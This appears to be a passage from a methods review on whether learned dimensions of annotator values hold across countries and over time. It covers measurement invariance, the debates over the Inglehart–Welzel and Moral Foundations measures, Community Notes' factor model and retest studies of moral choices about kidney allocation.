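Here ξ is a person's position on the dimension and ε is noise. The loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when the position rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the average answer of someone whose position is zero. Invariance comes in three levels, and each adds a requirement to the one above it:

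| Level | What must match across populations | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the dimension | Its general structure |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Differences between people within each population |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Population averages |

Sühr and colleagues also give a stricter definition, in which people at the same position must have the same distribution of answers, including the noise, whatever group they belong to.

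A shifted intercept can look like a difference in values. Suppose people in countries P and Q rate the statement "Children should obey their parents" from 1 to 5. In both countries, people's positions on the dimension have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loading is 0.5. But the translation used in Q has a milder word for "obey", so the intercept is 3.6 there and 3.0 in P. Because the average position is 0, these are also the average answers. A researcher who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that the countries' average positions differ by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations. That would put the average person in Q above 88% of people in P, although the two populations hold the same views.

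If four questions have the same loading and only one is mistranslated, the false difference falls to 0.3, and the faulty question is easy to identify because the other three show no gap. If all four intercepts rise by 0.6, perhaps because people in Q tend to agree with whatever they read, the answers look the same as they would if the countries really differed by 1.2. No invariance test can detect this from those four questions. Adding statements worded the other way, such as "Children should question their parents", would help, because people who agree with everything would agree with these too.

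Choices between two responses have the same problem. Suppose the average annotator in both countries is indifferent between traditional and secular answers, but clumsy wording in Q's language lowers the log-odds of choosing the traditional answers by 1. Annotators in Q then choose them 27% of the time instead of 50%, and a model without intercepts gives an average weight of −1 on tradition. A free intercept for every item in each country would not solve this, because the intercepts could then account for real differences in average weights. Researchers have to hold most intercepts equal across countries, and they need a reason to trust those items, such as several independent translations that give the same result.

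### Comparing bases fitted separately

Unlike a questionnaire, a learned basis doesn't come with a theory of which question belongs to which dimension, so researchers can test whether the dimensions hold in other populations by fitting each population separately and measuring how similar the resulting bases are. A single fit to everyone can't test this, because it gives every population the same basis.

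Principal angles compare two whole bases. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one basis's span and any direction in the other's. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Suppose frankness, gentleness and formality are directions at right angles to one another. P's basis contains frankness and gentleness, while Q's contains frankness and a mixture of 0.8 gentleness and 0.6 formality. The first angle is 0° because both bases contain frankness. The second is about 37° because its cosine is 0.8. Mixing the dimensions within either basis changes neither angle. To compute the angles, researchers rewrite each basis as a table of directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, multiply the two tables together and run an SVD on the product. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles.

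Two bases agree more by chance when the space containing them has fewer dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random bases of eight dimensions typically have a largest cosine of about 0.09. But if researchers describe each dimension by its loadings on ten items, the space has only ten dimensions, so any two sets of eight must share at least six independent directions (8 + 8 − 10 = 6).

Angles in embedding space can also make similar bases look different, as happened with Eldagla and colleagues' two half-samples. A safer method is to score the same responses with both bases and compute the angles between the two tables of scores.

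Procrustes rotation lines up two bases so that researchers can compare them dimension by dimension. If A and B are the tables of item loadings from the two countries, it finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that minimizes the squared differences between A and B × R. The SVD of Bᵀ × A (Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged) is U × S × Vᵀ, and the best R is U × Vᵀ. If one country's fit returns frankness and gentleness while the other's returns their sum and difference, scaled to the same length, the rotation makes the two match exactly. Minimizing the differences also makes unrelated tables look somewhat alike. Researchers can measure this effect by shuffling the items in one table and repeating the rotation.

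They can then compare each pair of matched dimensions with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which divides the sum of the products of the loadings by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

By a common convention, a φ of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means that the dimensions are practically the same. But φ can be misleadingly high when all the loadings are positive. If four items load 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in P and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in Q, φ is 0.92, even though the item that measures the dimension best in P measures it worst in Q. Halving every loading in one country leaves φ unchanged, so even a φ of 1 doesn't establish metric invariance. φ also provides no evidence about intercepts, so it can't justify comparing averages.

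### The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions

The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions come from differences between countries. In the standard version, the researchers averaged each country's answers to ten World Values Survey questions and ran a factor analysis on the averages. Questions about God, abortion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority define the traditional versus secular-rational dimension. Questions about trust, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and the priority given to economic and physical security define the survival versus self-expression dimension.

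*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that the two dimensions explain over 70% of the variance between countries. They may explain much less of the variance between individuals. Suppose 10% of the variance in answers to each of two questions comes from the same national difference, and the other 90% comes from individual differences that are unrelated across the questions. Across people, the answers correlate at only 0.1, but with 1,000 people per country, the national averages correlate at 0.99. One dimension then explains almost all the variance between national averages, but once we know a person's country, their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the other.

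Christian Welzel later developed a related index of emancipative values, which averages measures of autonomy, equality, choice and voice. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) found that the index's scale is not invariant across countries or broader cultural zones, and that it mixes value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes such as effective democracy. The paper's supplement describes tests across ten zones. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *GYROval*, a benchmark that scores language models on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, that only the part about personal choice proved equivalent across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes an earlier attempt to test self-expression values. The models did not converge, which he attributes to too much non-invariance.

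Welzel and Inglehart (2016) object to these tests in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its external linkages, meaning its relationships with things it ought to predict, rather than by how closely its items go together. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that the usual standard leads scholars to reject measures that are strongly related to what they ought to predict.

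But bias can create external linkages too. Suppose countries' true average values are unrelated to democracy, but people in democracies feel freer to give liberal answers. If this bias varies as much as the true values, is independent of them, and has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy, the measured index will still have a correlation of 0.57 with democracy. Researchers would need linkages to variables unrelated to the bias, such as behaviour they can observe without asking anyone.

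Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, go further and attribute much of the problem to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Suppose the chance of accepting divorce follows the same logistic curve in two countries. Where the average position is 0, moving from −0.5 to 0.5 raises acceptance from 38% to 62%. Where the average is 3, moving from 2.5 to 3.5 raises it only from 92% to 97%, because acceptance is already close to 100%. A straight-line model gives a loading about five times smaller in the second country, although the question works the same way in both. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, describe the resulting non-invariance as an artefact of differences in group averages.

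This is a good reason to distrust linear tests of questions whose answers pile up at one end. Testing is still worthwhile, because a model that uses the logistic curve would find the same loading in both countries. The Bradley–Terry model already uses this curve for choices between responses. The argument doesn't apply to differences caused by a mistranslated question.

Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute both the statistics and the claim that the index is formative. A formative index is defined by its components, which need not be correlated. For example, a cost-of-living index combines rent, food and other prices, which need not rise together. A reflective measure assumes that one underlying attitude produces all the answers, so the answers should be correlated. Meuleman and colleagues say that their opponents don't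 give enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, adds that the simplest formative model assumes that there is no measurement error and that every question contributes equally.

Shifted intercepts can still distort a formative index, since one misleading translation changes the average. This defence also doesn't apply to dimensions learned from annotators, because a factored reward model is reflective, meaning that it treats a person's weights as the source of all their choices.

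A measure that fails a strict test can still be useful. Sokolov (2021) analyzes two measures of how people understand democracy, one liberal and one authoritarian. The liberal measure failed scalar invariance but passed the configural test and part of the metric one. A method called alignment could still recover its country averages quite precisely. It looks for the averages that leave most items' loadings and intercepts nearly equal across countries, while letting a few differ a lot. The authoritarian measure failed even the configural test, so its averages are much harder to defend.

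Annotation data provide modest evidence that the Inglehart–Welzel map relates to judgments outside the values surveys behind it. Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters into the map's cultural zones by country in eight datasets about the safety of AI-generated or online content. Adding zones improved the model's fit in six datasets and reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average. Zones also added information beyond demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity in six datasets. But zones reflect religion, history and economic conditions as well as values, so the improvement may not come from values alone. In PRISM and CulturalFrames, two of the six datasets where zones improved the fit, people from different zones also judged different items, so the apparent effect of zones may partly reflect differences between the items.

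### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Researchers built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from a theory rather than from patterns in people's answers. Its original version has 30 scored questions, six for each of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2011, Jesse Graham and colleagues tested it on more than 30,000 people, mostly visitors to a research website, and found that five factors fitted the answers better than one, two or three.

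Later studies found mixed support for the five factors in other populations. Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz (2019) tested a short form in 30 societies and found support for all five, but the loadings differed between Western and non-Western societies (configural invariance without metric invariance). Carissa Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) tested a short form in 27 countries and did not find adequate support for the five-factor model. In Britain, Craig Harper and Darren Rhodes (2021) found three factors, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty.

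These failures don't show that people lack the five concerns. If loyalty, authority and purity correlate at 0.9 with one another in one country and at 0.5 in another, a single factor captures 93% of their combined variance in the first country but only 67% in the second. A study in the first country could easily report one factor and a study in the second three, even if people in both recognised all three concerns.

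Individual questions can also distort comparisons between groups. One question about loyalty asks whether people are proud of their country's history. Someone from a group that the country once enslaved or persecuted might be intensely loyal to family and community and still answer no. The question's intercept would be lower for that group, and a researcher could mistake a judgement about history for a lack of loyalty.

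In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a 36-question revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), which brings the number of moral concerns to six. Davani and colleagues used these six in their study of offensiveness. The main cross-cultural test of the revision covered 3,902 people from 19 populations, about 205 per population, and used alignment among other methods. The results supported the six factors overall, but the relationships between the factors varied across populations.

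The revised questionnaire is therefore better for comparing populations, although 205 people is a small sample for estimating a separate 36-question model in each population. Its success doesn't mean that fitting a model to annotators' disagreements would produce six dimensions. Atari and colleagues wrote and selected questions to measure particular concerns, but the prompts that people send to a chatbot may rarely involve purity or proportionality.

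### One dimension in Community Notes

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, runs what is probably the largest deployed system that factors disagreement. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system codes these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits:

rating = overall intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

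The rater intercept measures how readily a rater calls notes helpful. The two factors measure whether the rater and the note are on the same side of whatever divides raters most. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the rater intercept and the factors. The basic threshold for displaying a note is a note intercept of 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

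Suppose the overall intercept is 0.3, and each rater has an intercept of 0 and a factor of either −1 or 1. A note about a scam has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0, and a note about a politician has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5.

| Note | Raters at −1 | Raters at 1 | Average, sides equal | Average, 90% of raters at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Politician | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

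If 90% of the raters are at 1, the note about the politician has the higher average rating. Its intercept is still only 0.2, because a high intercept requires support from both sides, so the system displays only the note about the scam.

The fit also penalises intercepts more heavily than factors. Suppose only raters at 1 have seen a note, and all of them call it helpful. The note's intercept and factor must together supply the missing 0.7, but the ratings don't determine how to divide it. If the penalty on squared intercepts is five times the penalty on squared factors, the total penalty is lowest with an intercept of 0.12 and a factor of 0.58. With equal penalties, both would be 0.35. The system therefore attributes one-sided support to partisanship unless it has evidence from the other side. *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory post, describes this as deliberate caution about displaying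 poor notes. According to the system documentation quoted in the post, the model had only one factor because the dataset was still very small.

### What the dimension captures in 13 countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings submitted by March 2025. After they removed raters and notes with very few ratings, the remaining table of ratings had 821,250 raters and 1.45 million notes, with about one cell in 9,000 filled. They fitted the equation once to the data from all countries.

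Raters are anonymous, so the researchers could not check their politics directly. They instead estimated the politics of people whose posts had received notes, based on which members of parliament those people followed. This placed each post author on the main divide in their country's follower network. Using an expert survey of political parties, the researchers converted these positions to two scales, left–right and anti-elite. They then tested how well a post author's position predicted whether notes on their posts had mostly positive or mostly negative factors. The figures below are AUC scores, where 50 is no better than guessing.

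| Country | Main political divide | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 86.3 | 68.2 | 86.0 |
| Australia | 82.5 | 80.9 | 80.6 |
| Brazil | 83.1 | 72.6 | 55.2 |
| Canada | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.2 |
| France | 77.5 | 78.7 | 58.9 |
| Germany | 84.0 | 81.7 | 77.2 |
| Israel | 72.9 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| Japan | 73.1 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| Mexico | 81.8 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| Poland | 85.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
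| Spain | 84.2 | 85.0 | 78.7 |
| United Kingdom | 78.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| United States | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

The single factor aligns with the main political divide in every country, but that divide varies. In France it is mostly left against right, while in Argentina attitudes to elites predict it much better than left-right position does. In Brazil, neither of these scales predicts the factor as well as the main divide does. The three American scores are identical, probably because positions based on only two parties can't separate one scale from another.

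A familiar label such as "left–right" doesn't guarantee that a dimension means the same thing in every country. In Poland, people who described themselves as left-wing in their profiles tended to fall on the right of the survey's left–right scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain that the scale mostly concerns economics, and that Poland's right-wing Law and Justice party supports some left-wing economic policies. The reversal doesn't affect their AUC scores, which measure alignment in either direction, but it would make a comparison of average positions between Poland and France misleading.

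The joint fit also limits what the table can show about whether the same dimension recurs across countries. People who rate notes from two countries link those countries' scales. Among people who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, and this overlap probably explains why the factor has the same left–right orientation in all 13 countries. But many people rate mostly notes from their own country, so a rater's single score can reflect different disputes in different countries. The study shows that one factor can follow each country's main divide, but it doesn't show that those divides reflect the same values.

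The choice of items also affects which dimensions appear. Political posts attracted 76.6% of ratings, and the analysis covered only authors who followed at least three members of parliament, so a political dimension was likely to dominate. The ratings also concern whether a note is helpful, not whether anything is right or wrong. Someone may rate a note as helpful because it embarrasses an opponent, so raters may disagree even when they share the same moral principles.

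### What goes unmoderated

Only 12% of notes proposing a correction received enough support from both sides to appear publicly, and 85% remained undecided. Notes about elections did worse than average in all four elections that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied:

| Election | Election-related notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
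| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. The researchers conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design. Their comparison doesn't show how many of the hidden election notes were accurate, and some may have deserved to stay hidden. But the equation supports the broader point, because an accurate note that only one side accepts gets a large factor and a low intercept. A chatbot trained only on preferences that everyone shares would have a similar weakness, since it would learn least about the questions that divide people most.

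### Stable disagreement among contributors

Since September 2022, Community Notes has raised or lowered contributors' standing according to whether their ratings match the system's final decisions. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this encourages people to guess the outcome instead of giving their own view. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the product of rater and note factors fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters on the minority side also fell, from 41.6% to 36.2%.

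The timing fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because Elon Musk bought Twitter within a month of their cutoff date and the American midterm elections followed soon after. If the explanation is right, ratings from before and after the change don't measure quite the same thing, and ratings from two populations with different incentives wouldn't either.

Their alternative is to trust people whose ratings are predictable, whichever side they are on. They fit the model once and compute each residual, the difference between an actual rating and the predicted one. They then refit the model, weighting each person's ratings by 1 divided by that person's average squared residual. Suppose two people often disagree with the majority, one in line with a consistent political position and the other erratically. If their squared residuals average 0.05 and 0.25 respectively, the consistent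 person's ratings count five times as much.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. Some contributors are evidently more predictable than others. But the method can treat contributors as careless when they are rating on a second dimension. Someone who consistently judges notes by the quality of their sources, regardless of politics, may have large residuals because the model has no factor for sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found similar prediction errors across countries, so whole countries are less likely to lose influence this way, but a small group within a country still could.

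### Recurrence and failure to recur

If separate fits to separate samples produce the same dimension, it is probably not an accident of one sample. That would justify using the dimension to describe how people differ within each population, but comparing the populations' averages would also require matching intercepts.

A dimension that appears in several populations isn't necessarily moral. People in every country could disagree about whether answers should use bulleted lists, for example. If every fit uses the same embeddings, the embeddings may be why the dimensions look similar. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with embeddings from a differently trained model. The populations also need to differ in relevant ways, and English-speaking members of one online panel may not.

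Failing to find the same dimensions in another country is harder to interpret than finding them, because noise can make identical dimensions look different. Suppose each country's estimated loadings have a congruence of 0.7 with the true ones, and the errors are independent. The two estimates will then have a congruence of only about 0.49 with each other, even if the true dimensions are identical. Researchers can check for this by comparing two random samples from one country, each as large as the samples they used to compare countries. If the congruence between those samples is also about 0.49, the lack of a match between countries is not evidence that their dimensions differ.

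A dimension can also disappear because people agree. If nearly everyone in a country is devout, religiosity will explain little of the disagreement there, even if it matters a great deal to them. It should then appear in the shared direction, as a common preference for religious answers. Researchers who looked only at the dimensions of disagreement could wrongly conclude that religion was unimportant there. Religiosity could also disappear if the candidate responses in one language were all secular.

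The public Community Notes data would allow a more direct test than the joint fit. Researchers could fit Japanese and American notes separately, then compare the two factors for people who had rated enough of both. A high correlation, after allowing for noise, would mean that people who oppose each other over American notes also do so over Japanese ones, while a low correlation would mean that the joint fit had put two different disputes on one scale. Even a high correlation might not extend to people who rate only Japanese notes, since people who also follow American politics may be unusual.

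## Testing whether the dimensions hold over time

A dimension can recur in many countries and still reflect only how people felt in the week they took part. Researchers have to test the same people again later to find out whether the dimension lasts.

### Three kinds of change

An annotator's answers may vary even when their weights stay the same. Annotator A, whose weights on frankness and gentleness are (3, 1), chooses the franker response on the trade-off item 88% of the time. If A answers that item twice, the two answers will therefore differ 21% of the time.

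The weights may also change while the dimensions stay the same. If A starts to care more about gentleness and less about frankness, A's weights might become (1, 3), and A would usually choose the gentler response.

Finally, the dimensions themselves may change. Suppose people who want chatbots to be cautious about medicine also want them to be cautious about law, so one dimension of caution predicts both preferences. If two years later some people trust chatbots with legal questions and others don't, regardless of their views on medicine, predicting both preferences will take two dimensions.

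Researchers can detect movement by repeating items within a session as well as across sessions. As before, a person's lean is their chance of choosing the first response minus their chance of choosing the second. If the lean is m₁ in one session and m₂ in another, then:

contradictions across sessions − average contradictions within a session = (m₁ − m₂)² / 4

When A's weights change from (3, 1) to (1, 3), A's lean on the trade-off item goes from 0.76 to −0.76. Two answers to that item still differ 21% of the time within a session, but 79% of the time across the two sessions. A's lean on the (1, 1) item doesn't change, so detecting the change requires some repeated items that force a trade-off. Memory affects repeats within a session most, so it can make the later session look more different than it is.

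Fresh items in the later session show whether the old dimensions still work:

| What changed | Contradictions across sessions | Old weights on fresh items | New weights on the old dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | As common as within a session | Predict as well as before | No improvement |
| The weights | More common | Predict worse | Restore accuracy |
| The dimensions | More common | Predict worse | Don't fully restore accuracy |

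Some changes fit two of these descriptions. If everyone's weight on frankness doubles, a researcher could equally say that the weights stayed the same and the values of the frankness feature doubled. The dimensions have clearly changed only if no set of weights on the old dimensions can reproduce the new choices.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

Much of the evidence on repeated moral choices comes from a medical question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed only the participants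 who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Instability on controversial pairs is listed as 10% to 18% in the abstract, but as 10% to 14% in the paper's tables. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

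These percentages are lower than the chance that two answers from the same person differ. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will differ 24% of the time. Allowing for differences between participants, the average for the controversial pairs is about 20%, not far from the quarter found in some language tasks.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. Answers were less stable when a person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). A Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights predicts this, because it gives two patients with equal scores a 50% chance each of being chosen. Changed answers alone are therefore not evidence that anyone's priorities changed.

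Close calls may be just as unstable when people judge chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. Preferences they had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded them from their tests of reward models. Leaving out close calls is a problem for a factor model, though, because they provide the most information about a person's weights.

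Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. They did the same for simulated people who followed one fixed rule.

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
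| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between real and simulated people as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the simulated people never chose inconsistently, and inconsistent choices make fitted models vary even if the underlying weights are fixed. A fairer baseline would add realistic errors to the simulated choices.

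Models of the same person from different sessions also agreed only about six points more than models of different people. The true gap is probably larger, because the comparison between people used models built from all of each person's sessions, which had up to ten times as much data and so contained less noise.

### Separating moral change from noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, this time described by eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session.

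Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. With few repeats, even someone who answered by tossing a coin would look fairly consistent, because the usual answer is whichever one comes up more often. Over six tosses, that answer comes up 66% of the time on average. For people with three sessions, a departure rate of 20% should therefore be compared with the 34% expected by chance, not with 50%.

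To separate change from noise, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each person's choices in each session. They measured how much the models from consecutive sessions agreed beyond chance, then divided participants at the median on this measure and on the stability of their answers:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
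| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models are the most likely to have fixed weights and noisy answers. The 49 people with stable answers but unstable models may have changed their priorities in ways that the six repeated pairs didn't reveal, or their models may have been imprecise. Results for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret, because noisy answers also make the models noisy.

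Keswani and colleagues report that this last group substantially changed the importance of different features over time (r = 0.74). But their measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it would rise even if the weights fluctuated randomly around a fixed value. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of real change because random noise would not depend on the interval. However, the correlation was only −0.12, and practice at the task could also explain it.

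Instability made people much harder to predict. A neural network trained on 80% of each person's choices and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Models trained on one session's answers also got worse at predicting the unstable group's later choices, and the decline was significant for three of the four training sessions.

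This deterioration was modest. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies that the unstable group's error rate rose from about 27% after ten further questions to 31% after 240. For the stable group, it rose from about 15% to 17%. Most of the gap between the groups was there from the start, so inconsistent answers or poorly fitting models probably caused more errors than outdated preferences did.

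### Reliability and habit

Inconsistent answers also make a dimension look less closely related to other measures. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between people. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. If errors in two measures are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

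Suppose the weights on a learned dimension have a retest reliability of 0.6 and a values questionnaire has a retest reliability of 0.7. Even a perfect underlying correlation between the two would appear as only about 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7.

The same limit applies when researchers correlate people's weights on one dimension at two different dates. If weights measured two years apart correlate at 0.45 and their reliability within each session is 0.6, the correlation between people's true weights is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. That indicates some real change, but much less than a true correlation of 0.45 would.

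Researchers can estimate reliability within a session by splitting its items into two halves, fitting weights to each half and correlating the two sets of weights. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, did this for annotators' average preferences about where adverts should appear. It used the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), to correct for each half containing only half the items. A correlation of 0.43 between halves then implies a reliability of 0.6 for the whole session.

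Reliability depends heavily on how many choices each person makes. If people's weights on one dimension have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their choices are close to 50/50, reliability is about 0.48 with 15 choices and 0.82 with 75. Two short sessions could therefore give the same person quite different weights even if their values hadn't changed.

A dimension can be highly reliable without measuring a moral value, though. An annotator who always picks the cautious answer, perhaps because it seems least likely to cause trouble, will be extremely consistent. Researchers can test for this by varying which moral position the cautious answer supports from item to item. If the annotator switches positions to keep choosing the cautious answer, the dimension measures caution, even if it is named after a moral value.

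The kidney study offers weak evidence of the same problem. Keswani and colleagues found that people with the most stable answers relied on the fewest features but still reported that many had mattered. Their importance scores matched their choices less closely than other participants' scores matched theirs. The difference was borderline (p = 0.05), and two other comparisons of stated and revealed priorities found no difference between groups.

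### Error or reflection

Researchers should average a person's answers and ignore their order if the answers change over time because of random error. But if they change because the person is still working out what they think, later answers deserve more weight, and an average may describe a view the person never held.

A fixed set of dimensions could hide such reflection. Suppose someone decides that a patient's children should count only if the transplant would add many years of life. A weighted sum of separate features can't represent that rule, so the model would treat some of the person's considered answers as mistakes.

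The evidence so far mostly suggests that changes in people's moral judgements over short periods are error rather than real changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, six to eight days apart, about sacrificing some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% switched sides. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found it hard to explain changes in moral judgement as people changing their minds for reasons. Answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgements about the dilemmas.

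Some changes in an annotator's labels follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) studied an expert who labelled three Sumerian myths more than once, months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but named the parts differently, using a similar sequence of labels shifted one step earlier or later. Random error would not produce that pattern, but the study covered only one person, and the labels described story structure rather than moral preferences.

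*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a more ambiguous case. Two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way, but the researchers also appear to have chosen the texts partly by how much the original scores differed. The original scores for such texts contain more mistakes than usual, so the second scores would agree better even if neither annotator's understanding had changed. Researchers should therefore choose which items to repeat before they see the first answers.

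In the kidney study, the people with stable answers used fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants might have been tired or formed a settled view, and that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. Kirk and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that 92% of returning PRISM participants still agreed with the preferences they had written down two years earlier, but agreeing with an old statement is easier than making the same choices again.

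### A retest that could decide

A useful study would have four sessions: at the start, two weeks later, after six months, and two weeks after that. The pairs of sessions two weeks apart would show how much each person varies over a short period, and the longer gap would give their priorities time to change.

Each session could have 80 comparisons:

- 20 repeated items, eight of them shown twice in the session, with the order of the responses reversed
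- 50 fresh items, assigned at random, with several people judging each one
- two pairs of identical responses, to check attention

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both reversed repeats and identical pairs in a study of how similar responses are. Participants gave identical pairs the highest score in 46 of 48 cases. Sessions should be fairly short, because *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that tiredness and carelessness increase as annotation takes longer.

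The decisive test compares how well weights from the second and third sessions predict choices on fresh items in the fourth, using the same basis and the same number of labels. Both sets of weights should predict equally well if instability is only error, but the third session's should do better if people have changed in a lasting way. Leaving out the first session reduces the effect of learning the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured that effect by having people label the same texts before and after their main work. Researchers should also check that reliability was similar in the second and third sessions, because less noise in the third could by itself make its weights predict better.

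Whether an average predicts better than the latest weights would not settle the question. Suppose each session's estimate of a weight has a noise variance of 0.08, and the true weight moved by 0.3 between the second and third sessions and then stayed there. The expected squared errors are:

- 0.17, using the second session
- 0.08, using the third session
- 0.06, using the average of the two

The average wins although the change is real, because reducing the noise helps more than including the old weight hurts.

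To find out whether the dimensions themselves changed, researchers could fit a new basis to some people's later choices and test it on other people. If the new basis predicts these people's held-out choices better than the old basis with updated weights, the dimensions have probably changed. Researchers can then use the tools for comparing populations to see how they changed, and compare two random halves of one session to estimate how much difference noise alone produces.

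A lasting change could still come from habit or tiredness. Shortly before the third session, researchers could therefore ask a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides of some of the issues. If reflection drives the changes, this group should change its views on those issues more than the other participants do, and keep its new views in the fourth session.

After the final session, participants could also see their conflicting answers without the dates, choose which ones they stand by and explain why. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used a similar check on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. When annotators reviewed their own labels and reasons, agreement between them rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that some of their disagreement came from mistakes.

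In the kidney study, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions. At that rate, the study would need to start with about 1,500 people to end with 500, and probably more over six months. If about 20% of repeated answers differ, 500 people would give a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points on the extra contradictions between two sessions, or somewhat more because each person's answers are related. That is enough to detect a typical shift in the chance of choosing a response, from 50% to 62%, but the study could miss smaller changes.
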